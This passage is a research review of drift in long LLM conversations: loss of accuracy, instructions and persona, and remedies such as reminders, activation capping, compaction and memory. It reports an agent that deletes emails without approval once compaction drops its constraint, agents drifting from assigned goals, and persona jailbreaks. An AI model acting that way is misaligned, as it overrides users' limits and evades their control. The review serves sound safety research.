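All the fitted slopes were negative. Dongre and colleagues take this as evidence of a restoring force, since a high divergence tends to fall on the next turn, but readings that merely scatter around a constant also produce a negative slope. After an unusually high reading, the next one is usually lower, even if nothing pulls it down. For independent readings with variance *σ*², the covariance between the level and the next change is −*σ*², so the expected slope is −*σ*²/*σ*² = −1. The change has variance 2*σ*², so the line explains half of that variance. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%, almost exactly what scatter alone would give.

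The fits also seem to rest on very little data. Eight turns give only seven changes, and every rank correlation in the paper is a value that seven points can produce. In a series that short, even a random walk, which has no equilibrium, usually gives a clearly negative slope.

The line used to estimate the equilibrium of 17.6 also implies that readings would never settle there. Its slope is −2.44, so a reading one point above the equilibrium leads to one 1.44 points below it, then one 2.1 points above, and the swings keep growing.

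The paper also offers a mathematical bound:

|*D*ₜ − *D*\*| ≤ *λ*ᵗ |*D*₀ − *D*\*| + (*ε* − *δ̄*) / (1 − *λ*)

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and *δ̄* is the average strength of the reminders. The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the conversation goes on. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the other term is negative. With *λ* = 0.5, *ε* = 1 and *δ̄* = 2, for example, the distance from equilibrium would eventually have to be at most −2, which is impossible. So the bound can't hold as written in the case where reminders work best.

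The mistake can be fixed by assuming that the restoring force is proportional to the distance from equilibrium. Constant reminders then lower the equilibrium by *δ̄*/(1 − *λ*), and the divergence stays within *ε*/(1 − *λ*) of the new level despite noise. But this version, like the original, assumes that *λ* is below 1, meaning that a restoring force exists, so it can't be used to show that drift levels off.

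The reference is also a different model. Llama and GPT-4.1 already differ in style in their first replies, so much of a steady gap between them may have nothing to do with drift. Measurements of GPT-4.1 against itself should be near zero. The paper gives them as below 0.05 in the text, but as about 0.7 in a figure and 1.8 in the fitted estimates.

The more modest finding that remains is that divergence from GPT-4.1 didn't visibly grow over about ten turns, and that reminders helped somewhat. This fits Zhu and Yuan's nearly flat results over twelve turns. Flat results could mean that models keep correcting themselves, that they weren't drifting in the first place, or that they drift too slowly to detect over so few turns. In the rewriting task, readings typically fell between 1.3 and 5.3 points from the fitted line, so a rise of 0.2 points per turn wouldn't be visible over eight turns but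 would add 20 points over a hundred.

### Runs of up to a hundred turns

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) followed conversations for 100 turns and found that drift leveled off, but with the models wrong about 90% of the time. In each turn, the user reports an event and asks about the current state of, say, a set of warehouses. The user might report that warehouse B has just received 40 crates of a part and ask how many it now holds. A program computes the correct answer, and nobody tells the model when it is wrong.

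| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The last column shows results when the model saw a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript. Harder questions don't explain the drop in accuracy, because even in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was only 10% to 14% with the transcript, compared with 82% to 86% with the summary.

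The transcript contained every delivery and transfer, so a model could in principle have worked out the right total at any turn. The summary gave the model that total, shortened the context and removed the model's earlier mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. In another test, on short sharded problems, Şenol removed only the model's replies, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 69% to 90%.

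The three models in the long test are old or small, and Şenol chose questions hard enough that each would get some wrong from the start. The newer Gemma 4 31B did too well on even the hardest questions available, so Şenol left it out. Recent models might collapse much later or not at all.

A failure like this is hard to notice from within one conversation. Şenol calculates that a monitor with data on whether each of the last 20 answers was right can reliably detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more from 80% accuracy. Real monitors usually don't have this data. The signals Şenol tried in place of accuracy, such as whether a reply's reasoning contradicted itself, gave no reliable warning.

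Models can also differ in whether they level off. In the medical conversations that Munnangi and Savage studied, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores dropped at the first follow-up question and then held roughly steady, while Llama's kept falling, to 38.8 at the sixth question. But only 40 of the 238 exchanges had a sixth question, so the later averages come from a different and much smaller set of patients.

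More recent models have been tested at similar length, but on documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gave 19 models editing tasks that come in reversible pairs. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them, which restores the original ledger if it makes no mistakes. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals, compared with 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6's and 71.5% for GPT-5.4's.

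Each edit was a separate session in which the model saw only the current documents and the new instruction. There was no conversation to drift in and no record from which to restore lost content, so the repair rate was close to zero by design. In a longer test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to about 59%, and none of the four models tested levelled off. The decline slowed, though, as the models lost two to three times as much in the first half as in the second.

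Even here, GPT-5.4 lost less than it would have at a constant rate. It kept 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. Losing the same proportion each time would have left 56% after ten. Perhaps content that survives one edit is more likely to survive the next.

The damage was also less gradual than the smooth averages suggest. About 80% of it came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, while other round trips left the document nearly perfect. This looks more like the sudden switch in the two-state example. After 20 edits, 96% of GPT-4o's runs had included at least one such failure, compared with 55% of GPT-5.4's and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Newer models fail less often, which delays the decline, but stopping it would take some form of repair.

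### Do errors become more random?

Output divergence can also mean the spread of results between runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error comes from such spread, and whether the share changes as the model works for longer. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that wrongly proposes the same almond tart in every run, and 1 for a model whose answers scatter evenly around the right answer.

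The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared runs of the same question. The longer half of the runs had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but about the same accuracy.

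Length may still not be the cause. The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case, the pattern comes from the questions and tells us little about the models.

Error-incoherence is also easy to misread because it is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a better model cuts the total error from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variance from 0.20 to 0.08. Its answers are more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

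In Şenol's long conversations, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini's repeated replies to the same turn became more similar in wording as accuracy collapsed. Şenol drew those replies from the same transcript, whereas Hägele and colleagues started every run from scratch, so the two results are compatible if runs diverge early and each then stays on its own path. That would also explain the wide spread in sharded conversations.

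Random errors are relatively easy to repair without human help. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several runs, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. They expect variance to build up over a long task unless something corrects it, as averaging does. Averaging works less well once a conversation has gone wrong. In the last 20 turns of Şenol's test, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question agreed with each other 64% of the time, but only 8% of its answers were right, so a majority vote would usually have picked a wrong answer. For averaging to help, the runs would have to start again from a clean state, which an agent often can't do after it has changed files or sent messages.

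## Do models lose their instructions and their character over a long session?

Models often lose both their instructions and their character over a long session, though some of the newest retain them well, and short automatic reminders restore much of the lost behaviour. A model can get every answer right and still drop a standing instruction, such as replying only in French, or stop sounding like the careful assistant its developers trained. Users may not notice, because the replies are still useful.

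### The 2024 test and its remedy

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* introduced a way to measure whether models keep following their instructions without using human judges. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and paired each with a test question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. Two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts then talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with the test question, and scored the answer, so the test questions never became part of the conversation.

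Over 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its own system prompt and gradually took on its partner's. It drifted even when the partner had no system prompt, so copying the partner's instructions can't be the whole cause.

The researchers suspected that the model's attention to its instructions was declining. They tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas simple dilution would have shrunk it with every token. They suggest that the user's text introduces unfamiliar material that competes with the prompt, while the model's own text stays close to the prompt. They acknowledge that the measurement shows only that attention and instruction-following fell together.

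Their remedy, split-softmax, gives the system prompt more attention without retraining the model. If the prompt currently gets a share *π* of the attention, the software replaces it with

*π*′ = *π*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1

and scales down the other weights so that the total is still one. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

Split-softmax reduced drift, but increasing its strength lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation lowered the score similarly. For the same drop in score, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repetition did, and it used no extra context. Split-softmax worked better early in a conversation, and repetition worked better later.

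### A fading prompt or a misleading transcript?

Later work supports part of the attention explanation. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a model two different opening texts followed by the same continuation, and measured how far apart its internal states were after *t* tokens. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t* raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7. At an exponent of −0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the continuation is ten times longer. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks of the same design, so training seems to make the influence of the opening text fade faster.

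Training might still remove drift despite that result, because the opening texts were mostly ordinary sentences with no bearing on what followed, and a good model may be right to forget them. The shared continuation also removes one way for an instruction to persist, which is through the model's own earlier replies. If a model has answered in French ten times, those answers give it a reason to continue in French.

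Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are a poor guide, because some tokens attract a lot of attention but carry little information. When Xiang increased models' attention to the instruction in multi-turn conversations, they tended to follow it somewhat better. In a related test, they also began to echo its wording.

The content of the transcript may matter more than how far back the instruction is. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated fund. The system prompt told the agents to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and news items pushed them to cut emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

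The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued to drift. Models that reasoned first resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently. Distance from the system prompt can't explain the failure, because the prompt was about as far back as it had been at the end of the models' own successful runs.

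A transcript can even influence a model more than a new instruction does. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. With reasoning enabled, Claude usually adopted the new goal.

Some of what looks like drift in these tests may be confusion about the task. Agents that took over often invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal reliably only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget counted, including existing holdings.

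Keeping an instruction in the model's context doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In one example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a user asks the model to begin every reply with the letter "r". By the fourth turn, the model had broken the rule both with an ordinary transcript and with software that kept the instruction separate from the old replies. At the tenth turn, it followed the rule again only with the software.

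### Assigned characters fade towards the default

Many services tell a model to play a character, such as a tutor who only asks questions. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 turns. The models gradually lost their characters' knowledge, style and personality, and responded more like they did with no character assigned. This happened faster when users asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when users interviewed the character. All the conversations fitted easily into the models' context windows.

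This drift had a benefit. Models playing a character at first answered more unsafe requests than the default assistant did, but they refused more of them as the character faded.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic reminders can stop the fading. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 messages per side. Four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

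| Reminder | Score at start | Score at end | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction written by a monitor model | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after reminders could take effect, so even the monitored conversations had already drifted somewhat. The monitor received the character description, the latest messages and a list of the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong, and wrote a few sentences of advice for the next reply. Sending the standard reminders only when the ratings had changed was no better than sending them on a schedule, which suggests that identifying what to correct matters more than timing the reminder.

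The 87% probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere, because the monitor received scores for the same symptoms used to measure success, so its advice targeted the test. Still, the remedy needed no human intervention, and the decline without it shows that recent models can lose a character within 14 replies.

### The Assistant Axis

The default assistant is itself a character produced by training, and a model can drift away from it too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, looked for this character in the internal activity of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

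For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, a model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, over the remaining answers. Each average gave the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when acting as itself minus its average activation when fully playing a role. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name or birthplace, and pushing it further often produced mystical prose.

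Other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns to test which conversations move a model along the axis. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them in place, while emotional confessions and demands to describe their inner experience moved them.

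The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The drift looks more like a response to the subject than gradual wear, though the subject also depends on the conversation so far. In one case, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in insider information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

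### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues tried to hold models in place with a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the activation at some layer, *v* is the direction of the axis and *τ* is a chosen limit, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* lies towards the assistant end. With a limit of 5, an activation at 7 stays as it is, while one at 3 moves up to 5. The method therefore does nothing while the model acts like its usual self. The researchers had to apply it to several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

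The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to agree to harmful requests. Without capping, these attacks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the best settings by comparing many on these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping works.

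The 60% figure also applies only to deliberate attacks, not to conversations that drifted unprompted. The evidence on drift comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with capping. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's delusions about an awakening AI, but it responded more cautiously with capping. None of the three models was among the most capable, and all ran without reasoning, so the method may work differently in the chatbots most people use.

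### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found little drift in conversations about code, but real coding sessions can last for thousands of steps. *ContextEcho*, first released in May 2026 and since expanded, uses 57 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex CLI that 29 people donated. The researchers copy a session at some point, ask the copy an unrelated question, and discard the copy so that the original stays unchanged.

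The researchers ask the model 25 questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A fresh assistant typically answers that it has no personal preferences, while one deep in a session may answer "Python". A judge model scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). The researchers then compare each answer with the one the same model gives after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler, which separates the effect of the session's content from the effect of its length.

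On the five questions closest to coding, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text of one long session than after filler. The gap didn't build up gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same figure by step 25. Compaction didn't reliably reset the gap, and shuffled text or text from unrelated sessions lowered scores about as much. So the cause seems to be real coding work in the context, not the history of a particular session or the slow loss of an instruction.

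The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.17 points with the main judge and slightly negative with another. The models' ranking was more stable than the size of their gaps. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had almost none, so newer models don't necessarily drift less.

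Whether naming a favourite language is a fault is a matter of taste, but some changes caused practical problems. After a real session, four older Claude models were 18 to 53 percentage points less likely to comply when asked for a single shell command with no introduction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one also tested on formats that fixed the exact output, did not have this problem with those formats.

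### A reminder of 78 tokens

To reverse the drift, the *ContextEcho* researchers insert a short scripted exchange that they call A-anchor. One message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. Another asks for one-line shell commands and gives an example. The researchers also write the model's replies, and the whole exchange takes about 78 tokens. These are the average scores on the five coding questions:

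| Model | After filler | After real session | Real session with A-anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

The A-anchor reminder did more than undo the drift. Opus 4.1's score roughly tripled even though the model hadn't drifted. The reminder seems to impose a new manner regardless of the model's earlier one.

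The researchers checked this with a placebo, an exchange with the same structure about unit conversions that never mentions the assistant's identity. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5 on four output formats that neither exchange demonstrated, such as a table with exact column names.

| Inserted exchange | Formats followed | Score on coding questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 1.54 |
| Placebo | 89.4% | 2.00 |
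| A-anchor | 90.2% | 2.91 |

On the new formats, A-anchor did not beat the placebo by more than chance would explain. Any short, disciplined exchange seems to make the model more careful about format for a while. On the questions about the assistant itself, the identity text made a difference of 0.91 points. But the reminder states that the model has no preferences, and several questions ask for preferences, so the reminder partly supplies the answers.

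### Does a working remedy reveal the cause?

A reminder would help under almost any explanation of drift, because it moves the instruction closer, gives it more attention, and adds an example of the right behaviour to the transcript. Split-softmax is more specific, since it changes attention but not the text. But giving an instruction extra weight could make a model follow it more often whatever had caused the lapse.

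*ContextEcho* tested the internal explanation directly by pushing Qwen 3 32B's activations back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. The activations returned towards the assistant end, but the answers didn't become more like the assistant's, and their score fell slightly. Position on the axis may therefore be a symptom of this kind of drift rather than its cause. However, the test changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap activations in several layers at once to get useful effects.

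The evidence suggests that drift has more than one cause. Models imitate what is already in the transcript, respond strongly to the latest message, and fall back on habits from training when an assigned character fades. Reduced attention to the system prompt may contribute to all three, but it can't explain why an agent keeps its goal after 30 good steps and loses it after 30 bad ones.

None of the remedies needed a person during the conversation, because someone had decided beforehand what the model should be like and the software could refer to that decision. This works for a fixed rule or character. But if the goal has since changed, as in the test where the system prompt switched from profit to low emissions, a scripted reminder of the original goal would steer the model back to the wrong one.

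## Can software do the re-anchoring?

Software can do much of the re-anchoring if the user has already said what the model needs. When a task's instructions are split across several turns, repeating the user's words recovers roughly a fifth to a half of the lost performance, and training can recover more. Choosing what to keep is the hard part. Automatic summaries usually preserve the task well enough for work to continue, but often drop the rules about how to do it.

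### Repeating the user's words

The simplest remedy is to show the model the user's earlier messages again. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In RECAP, a sharded conversation runs as usual, and the software then adds a final user message that lists every shard and gives the model one more attempt. In SNOWBALL, each user message repeats all the earlier shards and adds the new one.

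| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| SHARDED | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| RECAP | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| SNOWBALL | 65.3 | 61.8 |

RECAP recovered 52% of GPT-4o's loss and 44% of GPT-4o-mini's. SNOWBALL recovered 18% and 31%.

RECAP's last message contains the same facts as CONCAT, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with RECAP, even though it also had earlier attempts at the task. The difference must come from the conversation before the recap. Restating the facts doesn't undo the harm from the model's earlier replies, which fits the experiments in which removing those replies improved the next one.

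Laban and colleagues call RECAP unrealistic because the software has to identify the last turn. This is possible in the experiment because the shards run out, but in a real chat, a user who has just given the budget for a dinner may mention an allergy next. SNOWBALL avoids this by treating every turn as if it might be the last. However, the model can then answer every incomplete list, and those answers stay in the transcript. This may be why SNOWBALL did worse, although it also gave the model one fewer attempt.

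Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may make better use of a recap. The gains are consistent with the modest effect of the reminders Dongre and colleagues tested.

### Starting a new conversation

If the old replies do harm, the user can start a new conversation without them. Laban and colleagues advise people whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into a new conversation. Judging by the CONCAT results, a perfect consolidation would recover about 94% of GPT-4o's loss.

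The researchers consider this advice cumbersome because the user has to notice the problem and move the text. Software could do both at every turn. The harder problem is that the model that got lost also writes the summary. CONCAT contains only what the user said, but a model's summary of the snowball problem might include the 100 snowballs the model made up, which would look like one of the user's requirements in the new conversation.

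*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found a similar problem in agents, which treat a summary's inferences and its established facts alike. The researchers traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The entry was the source of the action, but the run might have failed without it too. One agent, Hermes, puts a notice before every summary telling the model to treat it as background, not instructions. The paper proposes a stricter check, in which a judge model compares each entry with evidence from the original history and the software deletes unsupported entries before the agent sees them.

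### What compaction leaves out

Compaction is an automatic fresh start. When the context window is nearly full, typically at 90% to 95%, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. Length triggers compaction, so it may come long after a model has gone off course, or interrupt one that is doing well.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects performance on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at 160,000 tokens, and twice or less at 380,000. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers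 when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

An agent can lose most of its history and still do well because its work is on disk, and it can reopen the files to see what it has built. But the rules it received at the start exist only in the context. The program-rebuilding task had three rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write its own implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and about two were missing after the tenth compaction.

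These figures come from only two programs, but they suggest that most of the rules that are lost are lost early. If every compaction dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would survive ten compactions, but about a third did. Rules that make it into the first summary may be fairly safe afterwards. The average could also combine models that keep nearly all the rules with models that keep hardly any.

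Salle and colleagues also examined real coding sessions between users and agents. Compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Benchmarks with a fixed goal and no user therefore make compaction look safer than it is.

An agent can break a rule that compaction has dropped. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sessions in which an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox. It was told to suggest emails to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent never deleted anything. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions when it received a message such as "continue". The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30.

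Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, but didn't restore the original behaviour. One possible reason is that the summary can also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam. A reminder would then conflict with that plan.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the chat histories, where summaries did worst, each joined more than 100 unrelated conversations. A summariser could easily treat a line from the first conversation as no longer relevant. But the loss also appeared in unaltered coding histories with constraints from real GitHub issues, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

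Summaries kept far more when the history was short, around 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but it also means compacting more often, and Salle and colleagues found that losses rise with the number of compactions.

A summariser may drop a rare constraint because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, the constraint may have appeared only once and taken up few tokens. The inbox instruction, for example, is seven words long, and an agent can describe everything it has done without mentioning the instruction.

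### Keeping a record outside the conversation

External memory is text that the software stores outside the transcript and puts back when the model needs it. The most obvious version saves everything. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the complete history to a file before each compaction and mention the file in the summary. This didn't help any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely problem is that an agent that has lost a rule has little reason to search for it.

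Selecting what to store works better. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that collects the user's constraints in a separate list and appends it to every summary. The extractor kept over 90% of the constraints in all three test settings, and the models then complied in 93% to 96% of cases. Asking the summariser itself to watch for constraints was much less effective and kept under 40% of them in the chat histories. Software apparently preserves rules more easily when that is a separate job.

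People can also keep such a record themselves. *Context Anchoring* (Garg, 2026), an article by a Thoughtworks engineer on Martin Fowler's software site, recommends a short document for each feature a programmer builds with an AI assistant. The example document, for a service that sends notifications, has fewer than fifty lines. It lists constraints, open questions, progress and decisions, with the reason for each decision and the rejected alternative. For instance, the programmer rejected an extra layer called RetryQueue and used the queueing tool BullMQ directly, because BullMQ's built-in retries were good enough.

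Garg expects an automatic summary to lose the reasons behind decisions. It may record that a project uses the database PostgreSQL but not why, and the assistant may then suggest a design better suited to the kind of database the team ruled out. The code doesn't help, since it doesn't show what the team rejected. In the example, sharing the document at the start of the third session took thirty seconds and replaced having to reconstruct 45 minutes of conversation. This is one engineer's experience, with no controlled comparison. The method also isn't fully automatic. The assistant sometimes drafts an entry, but Garg edits it and decides what belongs in the document.

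A model can learn to maintain its own memory. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a note of at most 256 tokens. At each turn, the model sees the question, its current note and one new fact, then rewrites the note. At the end, it answers from the question and the note alone. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to a reward. The only reward was for a correct final answer, so the models had to learn for themselves what to write down.

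The training raised Qwen3-4B's score on sharded arithmetic from 37.0 to 87.7. Its score on harder problems of a kind it hadn't trained on rose from 26.0 to 63.8, but dropped to 43.8 when the researchers inserted four irrelevant passages between turns. Including irrelevant text in the training raised the score with inserted passages from 43.8 to 57.0.

These gains are large partly because the set-up avoids two of the main difficulties of conversation. The software repeats the question at every turn, which is itself re-anchoring, and it signals when to answer. Until then the model only takes notes, so it can't commit to an early answer. As with RECAP, someone has to know which turn is the last. But Luo and colleagues also found that the trained models beat models trained on full histories even when both could read the whole history, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the note.

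Any stored record can go out of date. If the guest with the nut allergy cancels, a list that still includes "no nuts" will keep the almond tart off the menu for no reason. To keep the list current, the software must notice when the user changes or withdraws a constraint, and when a constraint stops applying, which the user may not mention explicitly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that repetition can make an obsolete plan look current, so a stale entry may do more harm in a list that the model constantly rereads than it did in an old message.

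### Training on conversations

Unlike the remedies so far, which change what the model reads, training changes what the model does with it. A simpler option is to tell the model to wait for all the facts, and *Found in Conversation* tried this with five small models. A rule in the system prompt raised the scores of two models on sharded arithmetic and lowered those of the other three. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 44.7 to 31.3. When the same model first had to judge whether it had enough information to answer, its score dropped to 4.4.

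Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for waiting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models on whole simulated conversations, so that each reply became part of the context for the next. The model received a reward for a correct final answer. In about a tenth of the conversations, the software withheld some of the facts, and the model received a reward only if it declined to answer. Training began with complete questions and moved on to longer conversations, of up to five shards, as the model improved.

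The sharded score depends on the balance between the two rewards. With a tenth of the conversations unsolvable, Qwen3-1.7B's sharded score rose from 59% to 72% of its CONCAT score. With half of them unsolvable, it fell to 27%, because the model had learned to decline almost everything.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* also uses reinforcement learning but trains only the last reply. It selects conversations in which the model did badly even though it can solve the same problem when given it in a single message. The model gets a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one if its reply would also be likely with all the facts in one message. In conversations where users start with wrong numbers and then correct them, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 66.9 to 82.2, but ordinary reinforcement learning, without the smaller reward, reached 83.6.

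Two other methods train without rewards. *Found in Conversation* first teaches a model to hold back or ask for missing values. It then trains the model so that the word probabilities for its final answer in a conversation match those it produces when it reads all the shards in one list. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar but also trains the earlier replies, using the probabilities the model would assign if it couldn't see its own previous replies.

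All four papers tested Qwen2.5-7B on sharded arithmetic:

| Paper | Before training | After training | Single message, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 59.8 | 79.2 | 82.2 |
| *Breaking Contextual Inertia* | 63.8 | 85.7 | – |
| *Found in Conversation* | 58.9 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 70.5 | 82.5 | 89.1 |

The last column gives scores for CONCAT in the first and third rows and for FULL in the fourth. The same model's starting score ranges from 58.9 to 70.5, so the set-ups differ and the methods can't be ranked from this table. In the three papers with a single-message score, training recovered between 65% and 87% of the lost performance.

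Other tasks remain harder. On commands to other programs, Li, Chen and colleagues raised the same model's score from 35.0 to 49.3, compared with 95.8 when the task came in a single message. Zheng and colleagues raised it from 17.8 to 46.8, compared with 82.2 in a single message. About three-quarters of the loss remained in the first case and just over half in the second.

Zheng and colleagues also compared several methods under identical conditions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.8 over four tasks before training, 55.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 57.6 after training with the method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, and 66.1 after training with their own. The 57.6 is a much weaker result than *Breaking Contextual Inertia* reports on arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues were testing a rival method and used only 100 training steps, so they may have underestimated it, but their result suggests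 that the gains depend heavily on the details of training.

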